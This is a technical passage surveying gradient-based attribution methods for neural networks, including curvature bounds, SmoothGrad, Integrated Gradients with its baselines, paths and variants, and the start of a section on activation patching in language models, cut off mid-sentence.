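The number of kinks doesn't determine the size of the error, however. Suppose the slope of the output with respect to t jumps by sᵢ at each kink tᵢ. By the end of the line, the output differs from the tangent by

Σᵢ sᵢ(1 − tᵢ).

In the first example, the slope drops from 0 to −2 at t = 0.5, which gives an error of −1. With 84 evenly spaced kinks that each change the slope by 0.01, the error is 0.42 if they all bend the output the same way, but only 0.005 if they alternate between up and down. The distance to the nearest switch is therefore a very cautious estimate of the gradient's range, and a scan can find a much longer range.

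### Noisy gradients

A gradient can also mislead because it reflects small ripples in the output instead of the overall trend. Let f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). Moving from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 1, but the slope at 0 is 11, so the tangent predicts a rise of 11. At x ≈ 0.003, the slope is about −9. Unlike saturation, this problem shows up when the user recomputes the gradient at nearby inputs.

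Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, trace much of the fine-grained noise in image networks' gradients to max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small window of activations. In the backward pass, only the position with the largest value receives any gradient, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. The pattern was weaker when they replaced max-pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient over the whole window. They also link the noise to striding, where a layer's output is computed at only some positions.

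Woerl and colleagues study a different kind of noise, the variation between networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They trained 30 copies of the image network ResNet-18, all between 87% and 89% accurate. For a given image, the variation between the copies' gradients was about 70% larger than their average gradient. This variation matters to someone who uses a network to learn about the data, for example to find which features of a tissue sample predict a tumour's growth, but it doesn't make any gradient less accurate about the network it came from.

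### A guarantee from limited curvature

A scan tests one change at a time, but a limit on curvature covers every change up to a given length. Suppose the gradient at x has length g, and that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. If the input moves along the gradient, the output starts to rise with slope g, and after a distance d the slope is still at least g − βd. Adding up these slopes gives a rise of at least

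gd − βd²/2,

which is positive for every distance below 2g/β. With g = 2 and β = 4, the rise is at least 2d − 2d², so the output is sure to be higher than at the start for any distance below 1. The guaranteed rise is largest at d = 0.5, where it is 0.5, while the tangent predicts a rise of 1.

For a change Δ in any direction, the tangent's error is at most β‖Δ‖²/2. If β = 4, a change shorter than about 0.22 keeps the error below 0.1. The sign of the effect is certain only if the predicted effect is larger than the maximum error. A change nearly at right angles to the gradient has a small predicted effect, so its sign becomes uncertain at a shorter length. Adding a second-derivative term to the prediction can reduce the error but requires more computation.

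At a single point, β is the largest singular value of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. In *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, Wang and Kong (2023) multiply β by the size of a small input change to bound how far the gradient can move. Their bounds held in more than 10 million attempts to disturb attributions. Wang and Kong assume that the gradient changes linearly near the input. A guarantee for a large change needs a β that holds along the whole path, because the curvature may be higher farther from the input.

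Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, every second derivative is zero, so judging by the Hessian at x, the gradient would be accurate at any distance. Wang and Kong therefore replace the ReLU with softplus, log(1 + e^(kx))/k, which rounds off the kink. A larger k brings softplus closer to a ReLU but weakens the guarantee, because the maximum curvature is k/4. With k = 10, the softplus version of the first example has β = 2.5, and the limit on the error for moving from 2 to 0 is 5. The actual error is 1, so the limit is correct, but it is far too loose to be useful for a function whose output only ranges from 0 to 1.

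### What someone can learn from a gradient alone

An applicant who was refused a loan usually can't run the bank's network, so they can't scan it. Günther and colleagues call a gradient informative for such a person if the functions consistent with both the gradient and the prediction f(x) are less able to fit random labels than the functions consistent with f(x) alone. They measure this ability by the Rademacher complexity. To calculate it, one picks random inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by a coin flip, finds the function in the set that best matches the labels, and averages the quality of the match over many repetitions.

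Ruling out some functions does not always lower this number. A decision tree's output is constant between its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at x rules out trees with a split exactly there, but Günther and colleagues show that the remaining trees can match random labels just as well. Polynomials follow the pattern described earlier for differentiable functions. The gradient is uninformative if the polynomial can have any degree, but informative if its degree and coefficients have known limits.

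The gradient can be uninformative even about a function that is easy to predict on a large scale. Günther and colleagues consider functions that stay within a small distance of a straight line but may have arbitrarily steep ripples, as in the sine example above. The outputs at two distant inputs would give a good estimate of the trend, but the gradient adds nothing because it may come entirely from a ripple.

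Whoever supplies a gradient should also supply the two numbers that Günther and colleagues propose, a radius r and a limit δ on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. Their proof that these numbers make the gradient informative also requires the recipient to know some limit on the function's slopes. The recipient can then use the curvature bound with δ in place of β. For example, if r = 0.3 and δ = 4, the prediction for any change shorter than 0.3 is off by at most 0.18.

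These numbers are hard to establish for a ReLU network. The gradient jumps at a kink, so no finite δ holds across one, and the radius can extend only to the nearest kink. For the MNIST networks above, the radius would be a few thousandths. The supplier also can't prove a value of δ by comparing gradients at sampled points, since the gradient may change faster somewhere between them. Günther and colleagues nevertheless doubt that explanations without any of this information would satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. Their theorems concern what follows from the gradient alone, so an auditor who can run the network is in a much better position.

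### Averaging and filtering the gradient

SmoothGrad averages the network's gradients over noisy copies of the input. This average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the original network's average output over noisy copies of x. The averaged gradient predicts the original network's response to a change well when both models respond to that change in a similar way.

For the rippling function, averaging the slope over noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives 1, which correctly predicts the rise of about 1. Saturation is harder to correct. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 puts 16% of the noisy copies below x = 1, where the slope is 1. The average slope is therefore 0.16, and the predicted fall from deleting the feature is 0.32, while the actual fall is 1. With a standard deviation of 0.3, almost no copies fall below x = 1, and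 the predicted fall is about 0.001.

Muzellec and colleagues propose removing fine detail from the gradient with a filter, a method they call FORGrad. They tested it on ResNet-50, a larger image network. For each combination of network and attribution method, they chose the filter that gave the best score on 1,280 images and then measured the results on 1,280 others:

| Method | Ranking score | Correlation with fall in output | Seconds per 100 images |
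|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Saliency map, filtered | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.45 | 47 |
| SmoothGrad, filtered | 0.37 | 0.44 | 48 |

The ranking score comes from removing and restoring pixels in the order of their attributions. The correlation compares the total attribution of a random set of pixels with the fall in output when a baseline replaces them, so it tests more directly whether attributions predict large changes. SmoothGrad raised both numbers but took about 60 times as much computation as a saliency map. Filtering raised only the ranking score, which Muzellec and colleagues had also used to choose the filter. They argue that the correlation is biased, because even random maps score higher on it if they contain more fine detail. They may be right, but these results still give no evidence that filtering helps attributions predict the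 size of a change in output.

They also compared the tangent's predictions directly with the network's outputs. The filtered gradient had almost the same error as the original, so the fine detail contributed little to the predictions, but removing it did not make the gradient accurate for larger input changes.

A filtered gradient contains no information from other inputs. Before taking absolute values, its prediction for a change is the same as the original gradient's prediction for a blurred version of that change. Covering a large patch involves little fine detail, so filtering barely alters the prediction, but it can greatly alter the prediction for changes to scattered pixels. If the output is saturated and the gradient is zero, the filtered gradient is zero too.

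Neither method removes the differences between retrained networks. Woerl and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps still varied with the random starting weights. Averaging the gradients of tens of retrained networks removed most of this variation, but the average describes what the networks have in common. Explaining a decision by one of them requires that network's own gradient.

### Altering the backward pass

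In an ordinary backward pass, each ReLU multiplies the incoming gradient by 1 if its input is positive and by 0 otherwise. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2026), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, replace this factor with Φ(z/τ), where z is the ReLU's input, τ is a constant and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. They call the result a soft pullback. A neuron whose input is just below zero adds nothing to the gradient but contributes to the soft pullback. The network's predictions stay the same because the forward pass is unchanged.

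Φ(z/τ) is the probability that the ReLU would be on if z varied normally around its current value with standard deviation τ. The soft pullback therefore approximates an average gradient over nearby inputs, and needs only one backward pass where SmoothGrad needs many. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, z is −1. With τ = 1, the soft pullback is 0.16, exactly what SmoothGrad gives with noise of the same size, so both methods make the same inadequate prediction of 0.32. They differ in deep networks because the soft pullback treats the neurons as varying independently.

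Satkiewicz and colleagues also use a double pullback, which moves the input a short way along the soft pullback and computes a new one there. They measured infidelity by replacing square patches of photographs. ResNet-50 and VGG-11 are convolutional networks, and PVT is a transformer:

| Network | Gradient | Soft pullback | Double pullback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 598 | 65 | 64 |
| VGG-11 | 378 | 54 | 35 |
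| PVT | 49 | 8.6 | 3.9 |

The double pullback's infidelity is 9 to 12 times lower than the gradient's. Satkiewicz and colleagues describe the improvement on ResNet-50 as several orders of magnitude, which is true relative to the saliency map but not the signed gradient. Part of the improvement may come from smaller attribution scores, because they do not report rescaling the attributions before measuring infidelity, whereas Yeh and colleagues did rescale them.

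Correlations, which ignore scale, improved much less. On ResNet-50, the correlation between the total score of a random set of pixels and the resulting fall in output was 0.10 for both pullbacks and 0.02 for the gradient. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation. On PVT, the correlation was 0.05 for the plain gradient and 0.03 for both pullbacks, and the gradient also did better when the test removed pixels in ranked order. Pullbacks seem to make the original network's response to covered patches somewhat more predictable, but the predictions remain poor.

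### Training a smoother network

The remaining option is to train a network whose gradient changes more slowly. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, motivate this with a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w·x). The rate at which its gradient changes with distance is at most the maximum curvature of H times ‖w‖², so halving the weights cuts this limit to a quarter. For deeper networks they use adversarial training, which searches for small input changes that increase the network's errors and trains the network to resist them. They also test a version that blurs the activations of an early layer.

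On ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten classes, the two changes cost a great deal of accuracy:

| Training | Accuracy | Ranking score of the gradient | Instability relative to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.13 | 2.74 |
| Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.13 | 2.88 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 66.6% | 0.19 | 2.77 |

The ranking score again comes from removing pixels in order of attribution. The last column compares the change in attribution to the change in output, and lower values are better. Neither form of adversarial training improved on ordinary training by this measure, although both made attributions more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell less, from 90.9% to about 81% for both forms, and the ranking score rose from 0.20 to 0.23 for one form and 0.24 for the other.

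In a study with 65 graduate students, Bhusal and colleagues found that the students trusted the maps from the smoother networks more. The students rated the maps without predicting the effect of any change, so the study measured how plausible the maps seemed. None of these tests measured how far the tangent stays accurate, so the evidence that adversarial training extends that range is indirect.

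Other researchers have trained networks to have larger linear regions, so that one gradient gives exact predictions over a larger range. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, compute a region around an input where the linear approximation provably holds, and train the network to enlarge it. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) describes a training penalty that pushes region boundaries away from the training examples. Ordinary training produced regions too small for meaningful guarantees, but with the penalty, the smallest change that alters an input's classification could be calculated exactly for up to 99% of test inputs, depending on the dataset.

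All these training methods change the model. If a bank adopts a smoother network before it starts making loan decisions, it can explain its decisions with that network's gradients. But if it has already refused a loan using the original network, the smoother network's gradient describes a model that did not make the decision.

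## Adding up gradients along a path to the changed input

Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along the line from the baseline to the input, and the sum equals the total change in the output. Dividing that total among the features is harder, and the result depends on which baseline and path the user picks.

### From one slope to a sum of slopes

Let x be the input and x′ the baseline. The points on the straight line between them are x′ + α(x − x′), with α = 0 at the baseline and α = 1 at the input. Call the output along this line

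h(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)).

By the chain rule, the slope of h is the sum of each feature's slope times the distance that feature has to travel:

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slopes taken at x′ + α(x − x′).

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating h′ from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right-hand side one feature at a time gives the scores that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defines as Integrated Gradients:

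IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores are the terms of a sum that equals f(x) − f(x′), so they are complete, and no further proof is necessary.

Adding up gradients along the path corrects the error in the earlier example of the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The gradient at x = 2 is 0, although the output falls by 1 when x changes from 2 to 0. On the line from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

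The proof requires a gradient at almost every point of the line, so the line can cross kinks in the function but cannot run along them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* assumes only that the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere in the input space, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out that this is not enough. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, so it has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

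Even in a network with many kinks, summing gradients along the path may give no more information than a single gradient. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, and the gradient stays the same along the straight path to an all-zero baseline. Integrated Gradients then equals gradient × input, so it also mispredicts the effect of deleting x₁ in the earlier example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

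### Choosing the number of steps

A computer can evaluate the gradient at only a limited number of points. The usual approximation divides the line into m equal steps and averages the gradients at the end of each one:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slopes taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m.

For the saturated function with m = 10, the slope is 1 at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and zero at the other six points (software usually sets the slope of a ReLU to zero at its kink). The score is therefore 0.8 instead of 1, and with m = 100 it is 0.98. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step gives exactly 1 with m = 10.

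The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the scores and f(x) − f(x′). *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that it equals the numerical error in the integral of h′. Computing the gap takes only two forward passes, which is a good reason to report it with any Integrated Gradients result. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends adding steps until the gap is small, and finds that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), although a translation network took 100 to 1,000.

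Accurate scores require a small gap, but a small gap doesn't guarantee accurate scores, because errors in different features can cancel. For example, the exact scores for f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline are 1 and −1. The formula above gives 1.1 and −1.1 with ten steps, and 2 and −2 with one step, but the gap is zero in both cases.

The remedy is to check the individual scores as well. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026), which applies path sums to a biological model, doubles the number of points until the absolute changes in the scores add up to no more than about 0.1% of the sum of the absolute scores. It starts by comparing 16 and 32 points. Three of the four reported cases used 32 points and one used 64. These numbers are low partly because the paper uses Gauss-Legendre integration, which spaces and weights the points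 so that a few suffice for a smooth function.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides the output of an image network among its internal pathways. The sum of the contributions became accurate with fewer steps than the individual contributions did. The completeness gap was below 1% of the output difference even at the smallest setting, 8 steps. The analysis used 64 steps, where errors in individual contributions were about a hundredth of a typical contribution.

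Language models tend to need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps and settled on 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen, whose gap shrank more slowly. The number needed can also differ between baselines for the same model. *XU-RS* (2026), which compares prompts with 128 reference inputs, used 512 points for 123 of the references and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradients, whereas using 2,048 points for every reference would have taken 262,144.

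Placing the points well can save some of this work. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate limit on the error of the sum,

½ · Σₖ |g′(αₖ)| · (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)²,

where g is the function under the integral and g′ its slope. With equal steps, doubling their number roughly halves this limit. The paper's method instead chooses the spacing that minimises it, which puts more points where the gradient changes fastest.

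### A correct total with incorrect parts

Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The slope with respect to each feature equals the value of the other feature. Both slopes are 1 at the input, so gradient × input gives each feature a score of 1. At a point (α, α) on the line between the baseline and the input, both slopes are α. Each slope averages ½ along the line, so Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of ½.

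| Change | Actual fall | Predicted by gradient × input | Predicted by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete x₁ | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Delete x₂ | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Delete both | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Halve both | ¾ | 1 | ½ |

Gradient × input correctly predicts the effect of deleting either feature alone, but not the effect of deleting both. Integrated Gradients gives attributions that add up to the exact effect of deleting both, but each one is wrong for deleting that feature alone, so an exact total doesn't guarantee correct predictions for partial changes.

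As in the earlier ReLU example, no pair of scores predicts all three deletions. If the three deletions are equally likely, the infidelity is 1/3 for gradient × input and 1/6 for Integrated Gradients. The lowest possible infidelity is 1/9, with scores of ⅔ and ⅔. Integrated Gradients does better than gradient × input on average, but someone who only deletes one feature should still prefer gradient × input.

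The error in the last row of the table can be corrected. Integrated Gradients spreads each score evenly over the distance to the baseline, but most of the fall in x₁x₂ happens early. Adding up only the gradients between (1, 1) and (½, ½) gives 3/8 for each feature, and a correct total of ¾. To explain a partial move along the line, a user can therefore stop the sum where the move ends, using gradients that the full calculation may already have produced.

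### What the baseline stands for

Integrated Gradients explains the difference between the input and one particular baseline. Higgs and colleagues consider this an advantage because the baseline makes clear which question the scores answer. For example, a loan applicant who wants to know the effect of a higher income and a smaller debt can use an application with those two values as the baseline. Every other feature then gets a score of zero because its value doesn't change, and the scores for income and debt divide the effect of the change between them. The same method works for an activation inside the network, with the replacement value as the baseline.

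A pixel that matches the baseline gets a score of zero, which is a problem when the baseline is meant to represent an absence of content. If the baseline is a black image, the black pixels in a cat's fur score zero, however much the classifier relies on them.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. The second condition is needed because a photograph of a microscope, with tiny and carefully designed alterations, can score zero for "elephant", and an attribution that starts from it would partly describe the microscope. For text, the paper sets each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) to zero. No word has this embedding, but the paper defends the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

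Higgs and colleagues worry more about unrealistic baselines. In a weather or climate model, the average state may never occur, and even a line between two real states can pass through states with no physical meaning. The network's gradients at those states count as much towards the scores as any others, although training may never have shaped its behaviour there.

The effect of the baseline is hard to predict. Bilodeau and colleagues found that a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than an all-zero one for predicting the effect of small changes, though both often performed close to chance. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested twelve baselines on two image networks with their own variant of the method. Constant-colour baselines gave similar results to a black one. Baselines that scrambled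 the image reduced the overlap between the attribution and the object by 56 to 80% on one network and by at most 15% on the other.

Averaging over several baselines makes the result depend less on any one of them, but it also changes the question. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws its baselines from the line between a reference input and the input itself. If every point on the line is equally likely, the average works out as

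(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂f/∂xᵢ dα,

so gradients close to the input count for more. For x₁x₂ the scores are ⅓ and ⅓. They add up to ⅔, which is the output at the input minus its average along the line. That may be a sensible summary, but it no longer gives the effect of moving to the reference.

### The order in which features change

The line between the baseline and the input need not be straight. For any path γ(α) from x′ to x, the score of feature i is

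∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ · γᵢ′(α) dα,

where the slope is taken at γ(α) and γᵢ′(α) is the rate at which the path moves that feature. Every such attribution is complete, by the same argument as before.

In the example x₁x₂, suppose the user deletes x₁ and then x₂. While x₁ moves from 1 to 0, x₂ is still 1, so the slope is 1 and x₁ gets a score of 1. When x₂ moves, x₁ is already 0, so the slope is 0 and x₂ gets a score of 0. Deleting x₂ first reverses the scores, even though the function, endpoints and total are the same.

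Averaging over all orders gives the Shapley value, which is ½ and ½ here, the same as Integrated Gradients. The two methods can also disagree, as in the example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. On the straight line x₁ is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients gives it the entire score of 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. The paper calls a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The Shapley value's practical drawback, according to the paper, is the amount of computation it requires. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! orders, and a single order takes 10,000 runs.

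Researchers have proposed other paths mainly to reduce noise, since a straight line may cross regions where irrelevant pixels have steep slopes. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) builds its path step by step, moving only the features with the smallest slopes towards their final values and recomputing the gradient after each step. It keeps both endpoints fixed, unlike Greedy PIG, which selects features in rounds and changes the starting point after each round. The guided path can be up to √N times as long as the straight line for N features, or 100 times as long for 10,000 pixels.

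An adaptive path can also make the scores unstable. Suppose a rule always moves the feature with the smaller slope, and the baseline for the function x₁x₂ is (0.01, 0). The slope is 0 for x₁ and 0.01 for x₂, so x₁ moves to 1 first and gets a score of 0. Then x₂ moves and gets a score of 1. If the baseline is (0, 0.01) instead, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Integrated Gradients gives each feature about ½ from either baseline.

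*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several other designs. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. IG² follows steep gradients to avoid saturated regions. Manifold methods use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic. This addresses the concern of Higgs and colleagues but makes the method depend on a second model. The spectral method breaks the image into components by singular value decomposition and restores the structurally important ones first, without a generative model.

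### Reweighting the steps

Other variants keep the path but change how each step's effect is divided among the features. *IDGI* (2023) splits each step into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. The second part has no first-order effect on the output, but it still raises some features' scores and lowers others. IDGI treats it as noise and removes it, which amounts to dividing each step's output change among the features in proportion to their squared gradient components.

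Myana and colleagues' variant, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), divides each step's output change among the features in proportion to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is the slope for feature i. The temperature τ, 3 by default, controls how even the shares are. This weighting is meant to keep the shares almost equal where the gradient contains little information and to concentrate them where it contains more.

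Both methods have a cost that a linear function makes visible. Let f = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1, 1), with a zero baseline and a third feature that the function ignores:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fall when deleted | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, or any other path | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| IDGI | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 1.84 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The scores in every row add up to 3, but only the path sums predict the effects of the deletions. The component that IDGI discards as noise is part of the correct answer, and ERIG gives a positive score to a feature with no effect. The completeness gap can't detect either problem, because both methods divide up the measured output changes, so their scores add up exactly to the total change with any number of steps.

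Myana and colleagues compared the variants on six image networks, using 200 steps and a black baseline. The figures below are averages over the six:

| Method | Restoring pixels (higher is better) | Removing pixels (lower is better) | Overlap with the object | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.6 |
| Guided | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 31.7 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 9.4 |
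| IDGI | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 1.9 |
| ERIG | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 2.0 |

The first two columns track the network's confidence as pixels are restored or removed in order of attribution, and the run times come from one of the networks. Guided Integrated Gradients improved little when restoring pixels, did worse when removing them, and took about 20 times as long because each step depends on the previous one, so the steps can't run in parallel. IDGI improved on both ranking tests. ERIG scored about the same as IDGI on those two, and its average lead over the next-best method across all the ranking tests was 0.44%, but its attributions overlapped much better with the objects.

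ERIG's largest gain was in stability, which measures how little the scores change when slight noise is added to the image. Myana and colleagues report an average improvement of about 47 times over the next-best method, but the size of the gain depends largely on how stability is measured. On ResNet-101, the largest absolute change in the scores was about 8,000 times smaller than for Integrated Gradients, but the change relative to the size of the scores was only 28 times smaller. A map can also be stable without being informative, since one that divided the output change equally among all the pixels would hardly change.

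Overlap with the object is also a weak indicator of faithfulness. When Myana and colleagues restored the sign of each slope in ERIG, the overlap rose from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25, but the restoring score fell on every network, by up to 0.3.

A more direct test, the FunnyBirds benchmark, deletes one body part at a time from synthetic pictures of birds and compares the fall in the class's logit with the part's total attribution score. On ResNet-50, the average rank correlation was 0.18 for Integrated Gradients, 0.23 for IDGI and −0.13 for the guided path. ERIG stayed within 1.5% of the best method's result on average. So the newer variants mostly produce cleaner and steadier maps, but show little sign of predicting the effect of deleting a part much better.

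### Why a complete score can hide the network's behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues show that some of these failures follow from completeness. They consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within some distance δ of its current value, and they treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user applies some rule to the attribution alone to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis.

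The rule's specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Each is calculated for the network on which the rule does worst. A rule that ignores the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can achieve a higher sum.

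A "linear" method, in this sense, scores each feature in a sum of single-feature functions using only that feature's function, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. If the method is also complete, each feature's score is its function's value at the input minus the function's average value at the baseline, so the score does not depend on the slope at the input.

The proof builds two networks with the same score and opposite behaviour. Let the input be x = 2 and the baseline 0, and suppose the user cares about values between 1.5 and 2.5:

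| Network | Below 1.5 | From 1.5 upwards | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x/3 | x − 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | x | 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Near the input, A rises and B falls. A rule that uses only the score of 1 must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both. Its specificity is at most 1 − p because of A, and its sensitivity is at most p because of B. The score can also change when the behaviour near the input does not. If A started at −5 instead of 0 and rose in a straight line to the same value at 1.5, its score would be 6.

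ReLU networks can easily represent both A and B. Making the range smaller does not help, because the distant baseline still determines the score. But if the range is small enough, the plain gradient can identify without error whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

For these reasons, Bilodeau and colleagues object to a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect. A score can also be zero because the function rises and falls again on the way to the baseline, or because effects cancel in the average.

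Their alternative is the repeated testing described earlier for the X-ray watermark. For a single feature, the number of runs follows from a short calculation. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect any effect of size ε within a distance δ. The output can't jump to ε and back, so an effect of that size must be visible over a stretch about 2ε/L wide. Each run at a random point has a chance of about 2ε/(Lδ) of landing there, and n runs detect the effect with probability

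1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

without false alarms. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the five runs mentioned earlier give a probability of 92%. Knowing L doesn't rescue the complete methods, because networks like A and B exist under the same limit.

### Dividing a total and predicting a change

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues for axioms because attributions are hard to test. When a score drops after some pixels are removed, the attribution may have found the pixels that matter, or the network may never have seen such a picture. The paper therefore sets out properties that any good attribution should have and looks for a method that has them. It borrows completeness from economics, where the participants' shares of a project's cost must add up to the total. Nobody there expects a participant's share to predict how the cost would change if that participant's demand rose slightly.

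The original claim that Integrated Gradients is the only suitable method was too strong. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, acknowledge the counterexamples and give four sets of axioms that do single it out among a class of attribution methods. One set consists of completeness, linearity, a condition called symmetric monotonicity, and the requirement that features the network ignores get a score of zero. They also prove that networks with ReLU and max functions get the same scores as their softplus approximations. These results are good reasons to choose Integrated Gradients for dividing a known total, but they don't answer Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorem applies to every method that is complete and linear.

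Taimeskhanov and Garreau reject the axioms as too restrictive and keep only linearity. They assign scores to simple functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then build other functions from these. With one natural choice of these scores, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary evenly between 0 and 1. For x₁x₂ at (1, ½), the scores are ½ and ¼. They add up to ¾ while the output is ½, so the method doesn't satisfy completeness, but each score can be interpreted on its own.

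A and B have only two straight pieces each, so *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) undersells the result of Bilodeau and colleagues when it argues that the result is unsurprising because it depends on complex models. The paper's own theorems concern a different problem, correlated features, and show that one score per feature fails there even for very simple functions. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the x₁x₂ example, a single score of 1 for the pair would correctly describe deleting both features and would avoid an arbitrary split, but it wouldn't describe the effect of deleting either one alone.

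A better objection is that the theorem describes the worst network in a large class. Training might rarely produce pairs like A and B, and a user who knows that the network is close to linear can rule them out. The experiments described earlier make this objection hard to sustain for tabular data, where the plain gradient sometimes beat the complete methods. They are weaker evidence against it for images, because moving single pixels may have been too hard a test for any of the methods.

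The theorem also doesn't cover the case where the user asks about the baseline itself. In that case, completeness ensures that the attributions sum to the exact change in the output. A forward pass would give the same total, so the path sum adds only a division of the effect among the features, which depends on the path. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask anyone who publishes a heat map to report the assumptions behind it. For Integrated Gradients, these are the output, the baseline, the path, the number of steps and the completeness gap.

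## Re-linearising inside language models

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, which is often hard to choose. The choice is easier for researchers studying a language model's internals, because they usually want to know how the output would change if one part of the model had the activation it has on another prompt. One more run of the model with that activation swapped in gives the exact answer, so they can easily measure the error of a single-gradient estimate and any improvement from taking more gradients or adding curvature.

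### Patching one activation

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, and every layer adds to these numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's list to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of neurons that processes each token separately. The last token's list determines the logit of every possible next token.

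Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in a controlled way. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use prompts in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone. The model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", so that "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. The output is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Measuring the effect of one attention head takes three runs:

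1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, overwrite the head's activation with the stored one, and let the model recompute everything that depends on it.

The effect is the third run's output minus the second's. Measuring the effect of each additional component takes another run like the third. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, for a 1,024-token prompt.

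Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda introduced, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt, a + δ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and M the output as a function of this activation alone. Then

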